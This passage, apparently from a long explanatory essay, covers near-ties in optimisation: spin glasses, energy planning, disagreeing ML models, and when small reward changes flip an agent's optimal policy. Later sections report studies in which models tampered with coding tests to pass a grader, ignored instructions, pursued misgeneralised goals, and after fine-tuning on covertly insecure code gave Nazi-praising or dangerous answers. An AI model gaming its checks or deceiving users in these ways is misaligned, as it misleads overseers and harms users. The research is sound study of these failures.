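| 0.995 | 10% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.98 | 20% | 2% | 40% |
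| 0.92 | 40% | 8% | 80% |

The last column follows because the misspecification has the same pattern of correlations as the values but is scaled down by s, so its largest value is about sB. The actual loss is far below the bound and shrinks with the square of the error, as the average loss over many lakes did.

The formula does not depend on how far the choice moves, so the choice can change greatly while its value barely changes. An error with s = 10% makes the result worse by half a per cent of B whether the new best path shares most of its crossings with the old one or none. By the same argument in reverse, the old solution remains almost as good as the new one under the changed objective.

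This reassurance holds only if the error is random and unrelated to what the optimiser selects for. When an objective leaves out something people value, the error consistently favours the same kind of option, and the calculation no longer applies. The loss is also measured as a share of the best option's advantage over an average one, which the model values at zero, so a loss of half a per cent may still matter if that advantage is very large.

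### Spin glasses and genomes

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, every spin interacts with every other, much as every pair on the teams has a score. Physicists had long believed that the model has many very different arrangements with nearly the lowest energy. Chatterjee proved a weak version of this in 2009. He showed that, with high probability, there are many such arrangements, and any two of them agree on only about half the spins, as two random arrangements would.

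"Many" again applies only to enormous systems. For a million spins, the stated rates amount to two arrangements, each worth at least 28% of the best. Chatterjee notes that these rates may not be the best possible. The paper also proves chaos in this model for arrangements drawn at random with a preference for low energy, but not for the single best arrangement, which an optimiser would choose.

If each spin interacts with only a limited number of neighbours, the amount of change depends on whether one compares neighbouring pairs or individual spins. Chatterjee proves that the old and new ground states always partly match in which neighbouring pairs are aligned and which are not. They may still differ in about half of the individual spins, because flipping a large block reverses every spin inside it but changes the alignment only of pairs that straddle its border.

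Biologists use the NK model to study how interactions between genes shape evolution. In the model, a genome has N genes, each with two variants, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and those of the next K genes. When K is 0, every gene has its own best variant, just as every person in the earlier example had a best team. As K grows, a change that improves one gene's contribution can reduce its neighbours' contributions.

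Chatterjee shows that the average fitness of the best genome stays between about 0.56N and 1.18N whatever K is, while its variance is at most a constant times N/K. When N and K are both large, many nearly unrelated genomes have almost the highest fitness. But Chatterjee's theorem guarantees even three such genomes only when K is far above 4,096, and Chatterjee says it is not yet relevant to realistic genomes. Its measure of similarity also includes only stretches of K + 1 consecutive matching genes, so when K is large, a few scattered differences can make two genomes count as nearly unrelated.

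### Energy systems at nearly the same cost

These theorems show that near-ties can be typical, but the rates they give are too slow to predict how often near-ties occur in practice. Some measurements come from energy planning. Planners use models with thousands of variables to find the cheapest mix of technologies that meets demand. Some then set a tolerance, such as 10% above the lowest cost, and search for the most varied designs within it.

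*Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) reports that earlier research had found energy system designs can differ widely without large differences in cost. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) found the same for imported fuels made with renewable electricity. The designs within 10% of the lowest cost had distinct combinations of solar panels, wind turbines, batteries, hydrogen tanks and electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen).

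Lists of alternatives may understate the variety. *ORACLE* (2025) tested several search methods on a model of Switzerland's national energy system and found that existing methods missed significant parts of the near-optimal range. Real systems also do not necessarily follow the cheapest path. *G-ORACLE* (2026) cites Trutnevyte's finding that a national electricity system developed very differently from the cost-optimal path.

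*Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt et al., 2026) measured how quickly the range widens, though for an industrial energy system in Germany rather than a national one. The study used several scenarios for future energy and carbon prices, and a plan's regret in each scenario is its extra cost over the cheapest plan for those prices. The lowest worst-case regret of any plan was 2.2%. Raising the limit from there to 3.5%, a sixth of the way to 10%, let the capacities of the various technologies range on average about 60% as widely as they could at 10%.

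Schricker and colleagues found that a large share of this variety is surplus capacity that would mostly stand idle. Planners could build it in addition to other equipment rather than instead of it, so many of the solutions differ less than they seem to.

The near-best plans in the German model also form one broad, almost flat summit rather than separate peaks. All costs and constraints in the model are linear, so a mixture of two acceptable plans is itself acceptable. If one plan relies on batteries and another on hydrogen, a plan with half of each costs no more than the average of the two. A small change in prices can still move the cheapest plan from one side of the summit to the other, as it did with the fuel company's deliveries, because a linear model has no curvature to keep the optimum from moving far. But a planner who dislikes both extremes can choose something in between, which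 is not possible when a deep valley separates two peaks.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Machine learning produces another kind of near-tie, in which models with almost the same accuracy make different predictions about the same person. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several people give incompatible accounts of one crime.

*Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* (Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho, 2026) compares five models trained on data from about 4,400 covid-19 patients in Brazil to predict who would die in hospital. Each model had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86. The AUC, the usual measure of such a model, is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. All five models were correct for 66.5% of the test patients and all five were wrong for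 11.5%. For the remaining 22%, whether the prediction was correct depended on the model.

Models with the same AUC can differ in ways that matter to patients. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 6,087 people who might have had a blood clot in a leg vein. A standard logistic regression and a neural network both had an AUC of 0.84. But when doctors treat a risk above 2% as a warning, the regression misses about 2% of the clots and correctly clears 31% of the people without one, while the neural network misses 18% and correctly clears 75%. Among the 1,146 people who had clots, the regression would miss roughly 23 and the neural network 206. Some patients were also close to the threshold, including one whose estimated risk was 2.8% in one model and 1.2% in another with the same AUC.

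Near-best models can also disagree much less than their number suggests. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a scoring system that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate whether people will reoffend. They found 78 similarly accurate scoring rules that gave considerably different weights to the risk factors. But two rules picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people close to the cutoff between the two predictions.

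Accuracy does not explain this agreement, because by Singh and Castillo's bound, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people could still give different predictions up to 46% of the time. In Catalonia the models tended to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped, such as the requirement that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score. The models therefore make similar predictions even though their weights are very different.

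Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, 2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in random details of training. On pictures of clothing, average accuracy was about 93%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Networks with different random starting weights often disagreed with each other more than networks that saw the data in a different order, even though fewer of them came close to the best accuracy. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor measure of how different they are.

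Changing the objective can have a similar effect. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* compared health models tuned to different measures of success. Many gave very different risks for the same patient, but usually more than 70% of their classifications agreed.

The amount of disagreement researchers find depends on how they look for it. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained 253 decision trees to predict whether Americans were employed. Trees trained on the same 7,000 records gave fewer conflicting predictions than trees trained on fresh samples. The study's tolerance was 10 percentage points, so a tree with 67.6% accuracy counted as comparable to the best tree, which had 77.6%, though few people would call that a near-tie.

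### When near-ties are rare

Near-ties are less likely when there are few options. Two options with independent, normally distributed values come within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other about 6% of the time. Among 1,000 such options, the best two are that close a little under 30% of the time.

Strong curvature also helps if there is only one peak, because it keeps every near-best option close to the best one. In the invented lime field, every rate that earns within $1 of the maximum is within 0.32 tonnes of the best rate. With a hundred times the curvature, every such rate would be within 0.03 tonnes. But strong curvature at one peak does not rule out a second peak elsewhere, as in the example of the farmer with two crops.

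Near-ties between very different options don't always produce chaos. In another of Chatterjee's examples, many unrelated groups of options have best values within a vanishing fraction of one another, but one group's small lead is still large compared with the random variation, so the best option stays in that group.

When a strong consideration settles only one part of a choice, small errors can still change the rest. If Ann and Ben scored 10 together instead of 1, no small error could separate them. But keeping everyone together would score 10.1 and putting Cat apart would score 9.9, so Cat's place would still depend on a gap of 0.2.

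## When does a small change in reward change the optimal policy?

When a delivery robot turns north at a junction, the turn also affects which streets it can use next. Many AI agents face chains of choices like this, so an optimiser has to find a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An agent with two possible actions in each of 20 situations has 2²⁰ (about a million) policies, and some of them are likely to be almost equally good.

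### Rewards added up over time

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to the next state, which may depend partly on chance. The agent tries to maximise its total discounted reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If every step gives a reward of 1, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

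The optimal action-value function, Q*(s, a), is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E averages over the places where the action may lead. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in every state.

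Suppose the robot must stay on whichever route it chooses. The northern route gives a true reward of 1.00 per step and the southern one 0.995, so with γ = 0.99 their Q* values at the junction are 100 and 99.5. If the reward function is 0.003 too low at every step in the north and 0.003 too high at every step in the south, the computed values are 99.7 and 99.8. The robot then turns south and gets a true return of 99.5 instead of 100.

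The earlier results still apply if we treat each policy as one option, with its total specified reward as the objective and its total true reward as true welfare. The new difficulties are that an error can recur at every step and that changing the reward in one place changes Q* in every state from which the agent can reach that place.

### Where the optimal policy jumps

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, asks when the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward, mainly to explain erratic behaviour in language models. The analysis starts from a standard result about Q*. Let ε now stand for the largest change in the reward for any state and action, and let D be the largest resulting change in Q*. By the Bellman equation, Q* is a reward, which changes by at most ε, plus γ times a maximum of later Q* values, which changes by at most D. So D ≤ ε + γD, and therefore

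D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the reward can change Q* by at most 0.1.

Xu then proves that the optimal policy is continuous at a given reward function if every state has a single best action under that function and all reward functions close to it. (By Berge's theorem, a single best action in every state under the given function is enough.) When the agent has a finite number of actions, continuity means that a small enough change in the reward doesn't change the policy at all.

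As before, the choice in a state stays the same while the error in each Q* value is less than half the gap between the best two. At the junction the gap is 0.5, so a reward error below 0.0025 can't change the choice between the routes, which reverses at exactly that threshold.

This test can greatly underestimate the reward error needed to change the policy. If the robot could choose its route again at every step, going south once would reduce its return by only 0.005, and the test would rule out a change only for reward errors below 0.000025. The choice would still reverse at 0.0025, because both Q* values include the same future and most of the error cancels. The loss after the reversal would also still be 0.5, because the robot would repeat the 0.005 mistake at every step.

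When two actions tie for optimal, an arbitrarily small change in reward can change the optimal policy. Xu proves this by choosing the new Q* first and then finding a reward function that produces it. This is easier than changing the reward directly, because changing the reward in one state can change Q* in others.

Take an agent with a single state and two buttons, red and blue, each of which pays 1. With γ = 0.9, both have a Q* of 10. Suppose the agent's rule for breaking ties picks red. The proof then runs as follows:

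- Raise Q* for blue by a small amount h, and leave red alone. With h = 0.1, blue has 10.1 and red has 10.
- Rearrange the Bellman equation to recover the reward, R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]. Blue must pay 10.1 − 0.9 × 10.1 = 1.01, and red must pay 10 − 0.9 × 10.1 = 0.91.
- Check how far the reward has moved. It never moves by more than (1 + γ)h, which is 0.19 here, and the actual changes are 0.01 and −0.09.
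- Let h shrink towards zero. The new reward approaches the original one, but blue is the only best action for every positive h.

The agent therefore presses red under the original reward and blue under rewards arbitrarily close to it. In the example, the reward for pressing red has to fall because pressing red now leads to a better future, which would otherwise raise its Q* above 10. When the states and actions are continuous, Xu raises Q* by a smooth bump centred on one of the tied actions, so that the recovered reward is also continuous.

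Choosing at random between tied actions doesn't remove the jump. An agent might press each button half the time when they tie, but the slightest change in blue's favour makes it press blue every time. If the agent chooses uniformly among m tied actions, a small change favouring one of them moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to that action, or 90% when ten actions tie.

### What counts as a jump

Xu's theorem applies however similar the tied actions are. Xu treats a language model as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). If "big" and "large" tie, a tiny change in the reward can switch the model from one to the other, which counts as a discontinuity just as a switch from an honest answer to a lie would. A change of action in a state the agent never reaches also counts. The theorem therefore proves that jumps exist, but not that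 they change the agent's behaviour much.

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour, helps to show where the optimal policy changes abruptly. For a fixed policy, the total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, with weights that reflect how often and how soon the policy collects them. One policy therefore does at least as well as another when the rewards satisfy a linear inequality. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates a theorem by Ng and Russell that a policy is optimal for exactly those reward functions that satisfy a set of linear constraints. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that these functions form a cone, so doubling every reward leaves the policy optimal.

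Flat boundaries divide the space of reward functions into regions. The optimal policy stays the same within a region and changes when the reward function crosses a boundary. For an agent with 20 states and two actions in each, there are about a million regions, because every policy is the only optimal one for some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for that policy's actions and 0 for all others. At a typical point on a boundary, only one state has a tie, so crossing the boundary changes a single action. That change may matter very little, or it may send the agent down a different route permanently.

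Where actions are continuous, as with a robot's steering, the policy can also change gradually within a region. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) train agents to handle new tasks, including ones with new reward functions, without further training. They say that a small change in the reward can change the optimal policy abruptly, but usually changes it only slightly, with sparse jumps. Exceptions can be contrived, but they did not see any in practice. Their method depends partly on this pattern because it gives the agent similar descriptions of similar tasks. However, the pattern is a general observation from their work, and they did not count the jumps.

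*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that if a reward function is drawn from a continuous distribution, there is zero probability that two different patterns of visits to states are both exactly optimal, although many reward functions may have several patterns that are nearly optimal. Xu writes in the introduction that nearly equal values are enough for tiny changes to make the optimal policy jump, but proves this only for exact ties.

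Xu has a good reason to expect exact ties in language models. Their rewards are often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a great many different answers get the same score. Discounting breaks some of these ties, however. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer that ends after 100 tokens is worth about 0.90 at the start, and one that ends after 1,000 tokens about 0.37. Xu treats short and long correct answers as equally good, which would require γ = 1, but the theorems assume that γ is less than 1. (If answers have a maximum length T, one can drop the discounting and replace 1/(1 − γ) in the bounds by T.)

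### How much a wrong reward can cost

Suppose the reward is wrong by at most ε at every step. The true and specified totals of any fixed policy then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). This is the uniform error δ for whole policies, so the earlier limit of 2δ on the loss becomes

loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) bounds the loss in the same way, at twice the error in valuing a fixed policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. For the two routes, where ε is 0.003, the bound is 0.6 and the actual loss is 0.5. If the southern route's true reward were 0.9941, the same errors would still send the robot south and the loss would be 0.59, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

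A discount factor closer to 1 lengthens the agent's horizon by giving more weight to the distant future. This increases the possible loss and the possible total by the same factor.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible total | Largest loss when ε = 0.01 | Loss in the two-route example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | 5 |

In every row, the largest loss is 2% of the highest possible total, and the loss in the example is 0.5%. These percentages are reassuring only if the policies' totals differ a lot. If every available policy would earn at least 99 out of 100, a loss limit of 2 would not rule out any of them.

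A long horizon can also make the choice more sensitive to small errors. Suppose the robot can give up 0.5 of reward once to move to another road. The two roads are equally good, but the other one looks better by 0.003 per step. With γ = 0.99, the apparent gain from moving is 99 × 0.003, or about 0.3, so the robot stays where it is. With γ = 0.999, the same error per step adds up to an apparent gain of about 3, which exceeds the 0.5 given up, so the robot moves. The true loss is 0.5, far below the limit of 6.

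Mistakes about where actions lead can distort a state's estimated value much more than mistakes of similar size about the reward. Lobel and Parr describe a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a wrong model in which the agent has a small chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward. If that chance is half a percentage point and γ is 0.99, the state's value under the wrong model is about 67 instead of 100. An error of 0.01 in the reward would change the value by at most 1. The older formula, which Lobel and Parr improve on, gives a limit of nearly 50 on the change caused by the model error.

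The possible loss also depends on whether the error is in the reward or in the estimates of Q* from which an agent picks its actions. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if every estimate is within ε of the truth, the loss is again at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The formula is the same as the one for reward errors, but a small reward error can cause a much larger error in Q*. When γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can change Q* by 1. For an arbitrary error of 1 in Q*, Singh and Yee's bound is 200, twice the highest possible total, whereas the bound for the reward error is still 2. The bounds differ because an agent that optimises a slightly wrong reward exactly has Q* values that are all consistent with that one reward function, whereas errors in a learned estimate can cause a different mistake at every step.

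Singh and Yee warn that a small loss can be misleading when the agent's only purpose is to reach a goal, because strong discounting can make reaching it worth hardly more than never reaching it. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and is ten steps away, and γ is 0.5. Setting out for the goal is then worth 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the reward function wrongly gives 0.001 for each step spent standing still, standing still forever appears to be worth 0.002, so the agent never sets out. It fails completely at the task, but its discounted loss is only about 0.001. With γ = 0.99, setting out would be worth about 0.90 and standing still about 0.1, so the same error would do no harm. If people care only about whether the agent reaches the goal, the discounted total is a poor measure of true welfare, and the bound does not cover that error.

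### Do ties explain failures in language models?

Xu presents the theory as a single explanation for several failures in language models, including cheating on coding tests, ignoring instructions and giving persuasive but wrong answers. The explanation relies both on ties between actions and on incomplete rewards, which leave out part of what people want, but the theorems about jumps cover only the ties.

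Switching between tied actions does not by itself reduce the agent's reward. An agent that switches from the red button to the blue one still earns 10 under the original reward. As with the fuel company, the switch can cause a loss only if the actions have equal training rewards but different true rewards.

Xu covers this in a separate proposition, which writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. It considers a policy that is optimal for the training reward, under three conditions:

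- In some state, an action that the policy does not always take is also optimal for the training reward.
- Taking that action once, and then carrying on as before, would earn more of the missing reward on average.
- The agent has some chance of reaching that state.

The policy is then worse than the best one for the true reward. The proposition does not limit how much worse, or how large the missing part can be. Suppose a user asks for an answer in a particular format, and the training reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Ignoring the format loses 0.001 if that is all the format is worth to the user, but the answer may be worth nothing if the user's software cannot read any other format.

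The bound on the loss makes the second requirement precise. If the missing part of the reward is always between −ε and ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). So if an agent loses 60 out of a possible 100, its reward function must be wrong by at least 0.3 for some state and action. A tie or a long horizon can't cause a loss this large if the reward is nearly right everywhere.

The coding failures that Xu discusses have an error of this kind. In an OpenAI experiment, a weak grader checked only whether a program passed its tests. The model learned to tamper with the tests, and its attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. If an honest program and a tampered test tie with a score of 1, a negligible change in the reward could move the model from one to the other. But the harm comes from the grader giving a 1 to work that may be worth nothing, and it makes that error whichever option the model picks.

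The model could also cheat even when no policies tie for best. Suppose its honest programs pass 60% of the time and tampering always works. Cheating then scores 1 and honesty 0.6, so cheating is the only optimal policy, and by Xu's continuity theorem it would stay optimal under small changes in the reward. The designer would have to penalise tampering by more than 0.4 to make honesty score higher. A stable policy can therefore still be a bad one, and an agent can also switch policies abruptly without any loss.

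The same account fits models that ignore instructions. In a study Xu cites, training for correct answers to mathematics problems raised one model's accuracy from about 14% to 28%, but the share of problems on which it followed every instruction fell from about 16% to 10%. The reward gave no credit for following instructions, which is a large omission if users care about them. The results show that a model can get worse at something the reward leaves out, but they do not show that a small change in the reward caused an abrupt change in the policy.

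A reward learned from data can also have a large hidden error, as in the earlier example of the false answer. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a mathematical analysis showing that many realistic kinds of data don't guarantee that the learned reward's optimal policy is nearly optimal under the true reward. This problem would remain even if every state had a single best action.

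Xu also notes that when several policies are equally good under the main reward, designers can add a small bonus to make the preferred one strictly best. The proof shows that some suitable change of any size exists, but it doesn't show that any particular bonus is small. Xu's main example is a penalty of 0.0003 for each token by which an answer misses a requested length. An answer 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3, while being correct earns 1. The penalty may well be sensible, but it does more than break ties, because it can make a short answer that is probably wrong score better than a very long one that is right.

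The same questions arise when a model trains on several rewards at once, such as one for safety and another for helpfulness. Xu combines them in a weighted average whose weights depend on the text so far. If each reward changes by at most ε, the average also changes by at most ε, and all the theorems still hold. Xu points out that this requires the weights to stay fixed while the rewards change. If a change in one reward also shifted the weights, the average could change by more than ε.

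Discussing one experiment, Xu concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown but argues that its direction matters more. This is correct when policies are exactly tied, because any change in the right direction is then enough. When they are not tied, the change must also be large enough to close the gap between them, so researchers need to measure both the change and the gap to tell whether a sudden shift in behaviour supports the theory. Xu acknowledges that the theory has not yet been systematically tested in this way.

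## Do trained agents change behaviour abruptly after small changes in training?

The theorems about jumps concern the best policy, which training may never find. Training adjusts the policy in small steps, so it can stay on a lower peak, like the hill-climber on the two-peaked curve. The final policy therefore depends on the starting point and chance as well as the objective.

### Training is a local search

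Suppose each training run on the earlier curve, U(x) = −x⁴/4 + x²/2 + bx, starts at a random point between −2 and 2 and climbs from there. Runs that start to the right of the valley end on the right peak.

| b | Best choice overall | Share of runs ending on the right peak |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1.05 | 47.5% |
| −0.01 | −1.005 | 49.75% |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 50.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 52.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 58.5% |
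| 0.4 | 1.16 | 100% |

The best choice jumps when b crosses zero, but the share of runs that end on each peak barely changes there. The share jumps only at b ≈ 0.385, where the left peak disappears. The runs that would have ended on it, about 36% of the total by then, go to the right peak instead.

A researcher who trains one model with b = −0.01 and another with b = 0.01 could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If the two runs start at different random points, they end on different peaks about half the time, but so would two runs with the same b. If they start at the same point, they end on the same peak for 99.5% of starting points, so the researcher misses the jump in the best choice.

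In a neural network, the random seed acts as the starting point, because it is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the order matters mostly early in training for standard image-recognition networks. After that, different orders lead to the same region, meaning that the straight line between two of the final networks contains no noticeably worse ones. The training algorithm can matter too. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in some small networks the solutions with zero training error form separate regions with worse networks between them, and that different algorithms settle in different regions. Because all these solutions have the same training error, the objective cannot explain which one a network reaches.

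An older paper, *Cliff Diving*, plotted how average reward varies with a network's weights in 27 widely used reinforcement learning environments. It found frequent cliffs, where a small change in the weights makes the reward collapse. Updates from an algorithm called A2C often went over these cliffs, while PPO, which limits how much each update changes the policy, avoided them. The cliffs help explain why some training runs fail under a fixed objective, but they do not show what happens when the objective changes.

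*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured how much random seeds matter in language models by training models on the same instructions with three different seeds and testing them for human-like cognitive biases. For some biases, scores were near zero with certain seeds and much higher with others. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, varied slightly less. Averaging over the seeds measured a model's biases more reliably than any single run.

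A sudden change in behaviour is therefore good evidence of a jump only if researchers measured the change in training and found it small. The old and new behaviours must also be distinct solutions with similar training scores, and they must differ by more than behaviour varies between random seeds.

### Changing one reward model

Xu, who proved that the optimal policy can jump when actions tie, also ran experiments on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model that handles text and images. The training used safety, human-value and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each kind. Two of the trained models differed only in that the safety reward model was slightly modified for one of them. Xu reports significant differences between the two across a range of safety and human-value benchmarks.

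For a third model, Xu kept the original reward models but changed the data slightly, removing about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. This also changed the benchmark results considerably.

Changing one thing at a time is a sensible design, but Xu reports no repeat runs with other seeds, so the shifts could be partly or wholly due to chance. Training with two different software frameworks gave comparable results, which is some indirect evidence against chance, but Xu gives no figure for ordinary variation to compare with the shifts. Xu also says that noise in training causes differences between runs and that the paper's theory leaves this noise out.

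Xu also doesn't measure how much the modified reward model's scores differ from the original's. The number of removed prompts is a rough measure, but those prompts marked the boundary between requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse. Removing them might change the model's behaviour near that boundary even if no two policies were close to tied.

Researchers could score each of the first two models with the other's reward models, a fairly easy check that would help show how large the change was and whether there was a near-tie. If the modification changed every policy's average score by at most δ, and training found the best policy in both cases, each model would score within 2δ of the best under the other's rewards. A small difference in score between two models that behave very differently would indicate a near-tie. A large difference would suggest that the modification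 was not slight, or that training had stopped well short of the best policy.

Aggarwal and Welleck deliberately changed a language model's behaviour with a small reward term, a length penalty of 0.0003 per token, which is Xu's main example of a tie-breaker. They trained the model on mathematics problems. It learned to keep close to the requested length, and at every length compared it solved more problems than a model whose reasoning was subject to a hard limit.

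The result shows that a modest reward term can give designers useful control over a model, and Xu interprets it as a shift to a qualitatively better policy. But length can change one token at a time, so the model could have reached its new behaviour gradually. Testing for a jump would require training models with a series of coefficients between zero and 0.0003 and checking whether control over length appears suddenly.

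### Two goals that agree in training

Some agents learn a goal that coincided with the intended one during training, then competently pursue it in new situations where the two differ. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), whether it happens depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that also fit.

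In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so heading for the corner worked as well as heading for the cheese. In a fraction α of the mazes, the cheese was usually somewhere else.

This produces a near-tie whose gap the researchers can set. If the most a mouse can earn in a maze is 1, always heading for the corner lowers the average training reward by at most α. With α = 0.001, the mouse loses at most 0.001 of average reward in training, but it could lose nearly all its reward in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these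 policies pursues the wrong goal perfectly.

They then varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with several seeds at each value, in this maze and two others. In one, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In the other, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the wrong goal was to collect more keys than it needed. With the standard training method, the mice misgeneralised until α reached about 10% in the corner maze and the key maze, and about 1% in the dish maze. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough to prevent misgeneralisation in the video game CoinRun.

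A perfect optimiser would have needed far fewer of these mazes, because heading for the cheese is strictly better than heading for the corner whenever α is above zero. The best policy therefore switches at α = 0, but the trained mice kept pursuing the wrong goal at values of α well above that. Much longer training made them only slightly more reliable in the dish maze.

This study does well on all three tests. It states the size of the change, theory and experiment both indicate two solutions with similar training scores, and the results are averages over several seeds with standard errors. But the switch may not be abrupt. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained mouse for each value of α and moved the cheese around a single maze. Mice trained with a higher α found the cheese in more positions, so a mouse can head for the cheese in some parts of the maze and ignore it in others. The rise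 in α from 1% to 10% is also large, since it makes the informative mazes ten times as common.

### Narrow and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It resembles the mouse's problem because the examples fit both a narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves only when it writes code, and a broad one, in which it misbehaves everywhere.

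Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture with at least three seeds and asked each model eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When all the examples were insecure code, the models misbehaved in many unrelated conversations. When insecure code made up no more than 90% of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

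The misbehaviour remained but now depended on the context. The researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, misaligned answers with the code format | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers with the code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The models therefore seem to move from a broad solution to a narrow one somewhere between 100% and 90% insecure code. A likely reason is that when the training data is all insecure code, it contains no examples of behaving well in conversation. Each ordinary conversation added makes the broad solution fit the data slightly worse, just as each maze with the cheese elsewhere counted against heading for the corner. But the interval is too wide to show whether the move is sudden, and replacing a tenth of the data is not a very small change.

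Averaged over the eight questions, the rate with the code format rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased. On individual questions, it sometimes appeared abruptly past a threshold, or rose and then fell. To check these patterns, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models each at 20%, 50% and 90%, and the uncertainty ranges at the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. The shifts are probably larger than seed variation, but with two models and eight questions, some irregular curves are likely to appear by chance.

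It is less clear that the narrow and broad solutions fit the training data equally well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate, the size of each training step, changed during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss (a better fit to its examples) and better behaviour on unrelated questions. These differences shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that most were noise. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, misbehaviour increased gradually as the training loss fell.

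Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may have reached different solutions that were all broadly misaligned. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. If so, training consistently tends to produce the general solution, and a small change in the data may not be enough to change that.

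Attempts to block the broad solution have also impaired the narrow behaviour. The strongest method in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) altered the model's internal activity during training. It prevented broad misalignment completely, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Another method stopped fine-tuning from changing a set of directions in the weights that the paper links to the broad misbehaviour. This lowered a measure of broad misalignment by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for protecting a random set of the same size, but it also weakened the narrow behaviour. Neither result shows a narrow solution that fits the examples as well as the broad one does.

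Narrow and broad misbehaviour can also decrease together. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) added a training stage before fine-tuning models on risky advice. In one version, misaligned answers fell from 49% to 21% on the subject of the fine-tuning and from 41% to 17% on other subjects. A switch from the broad solution to the narrow one would have reduced mainly the misaligned answers on other subjects.

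### Changing a few words

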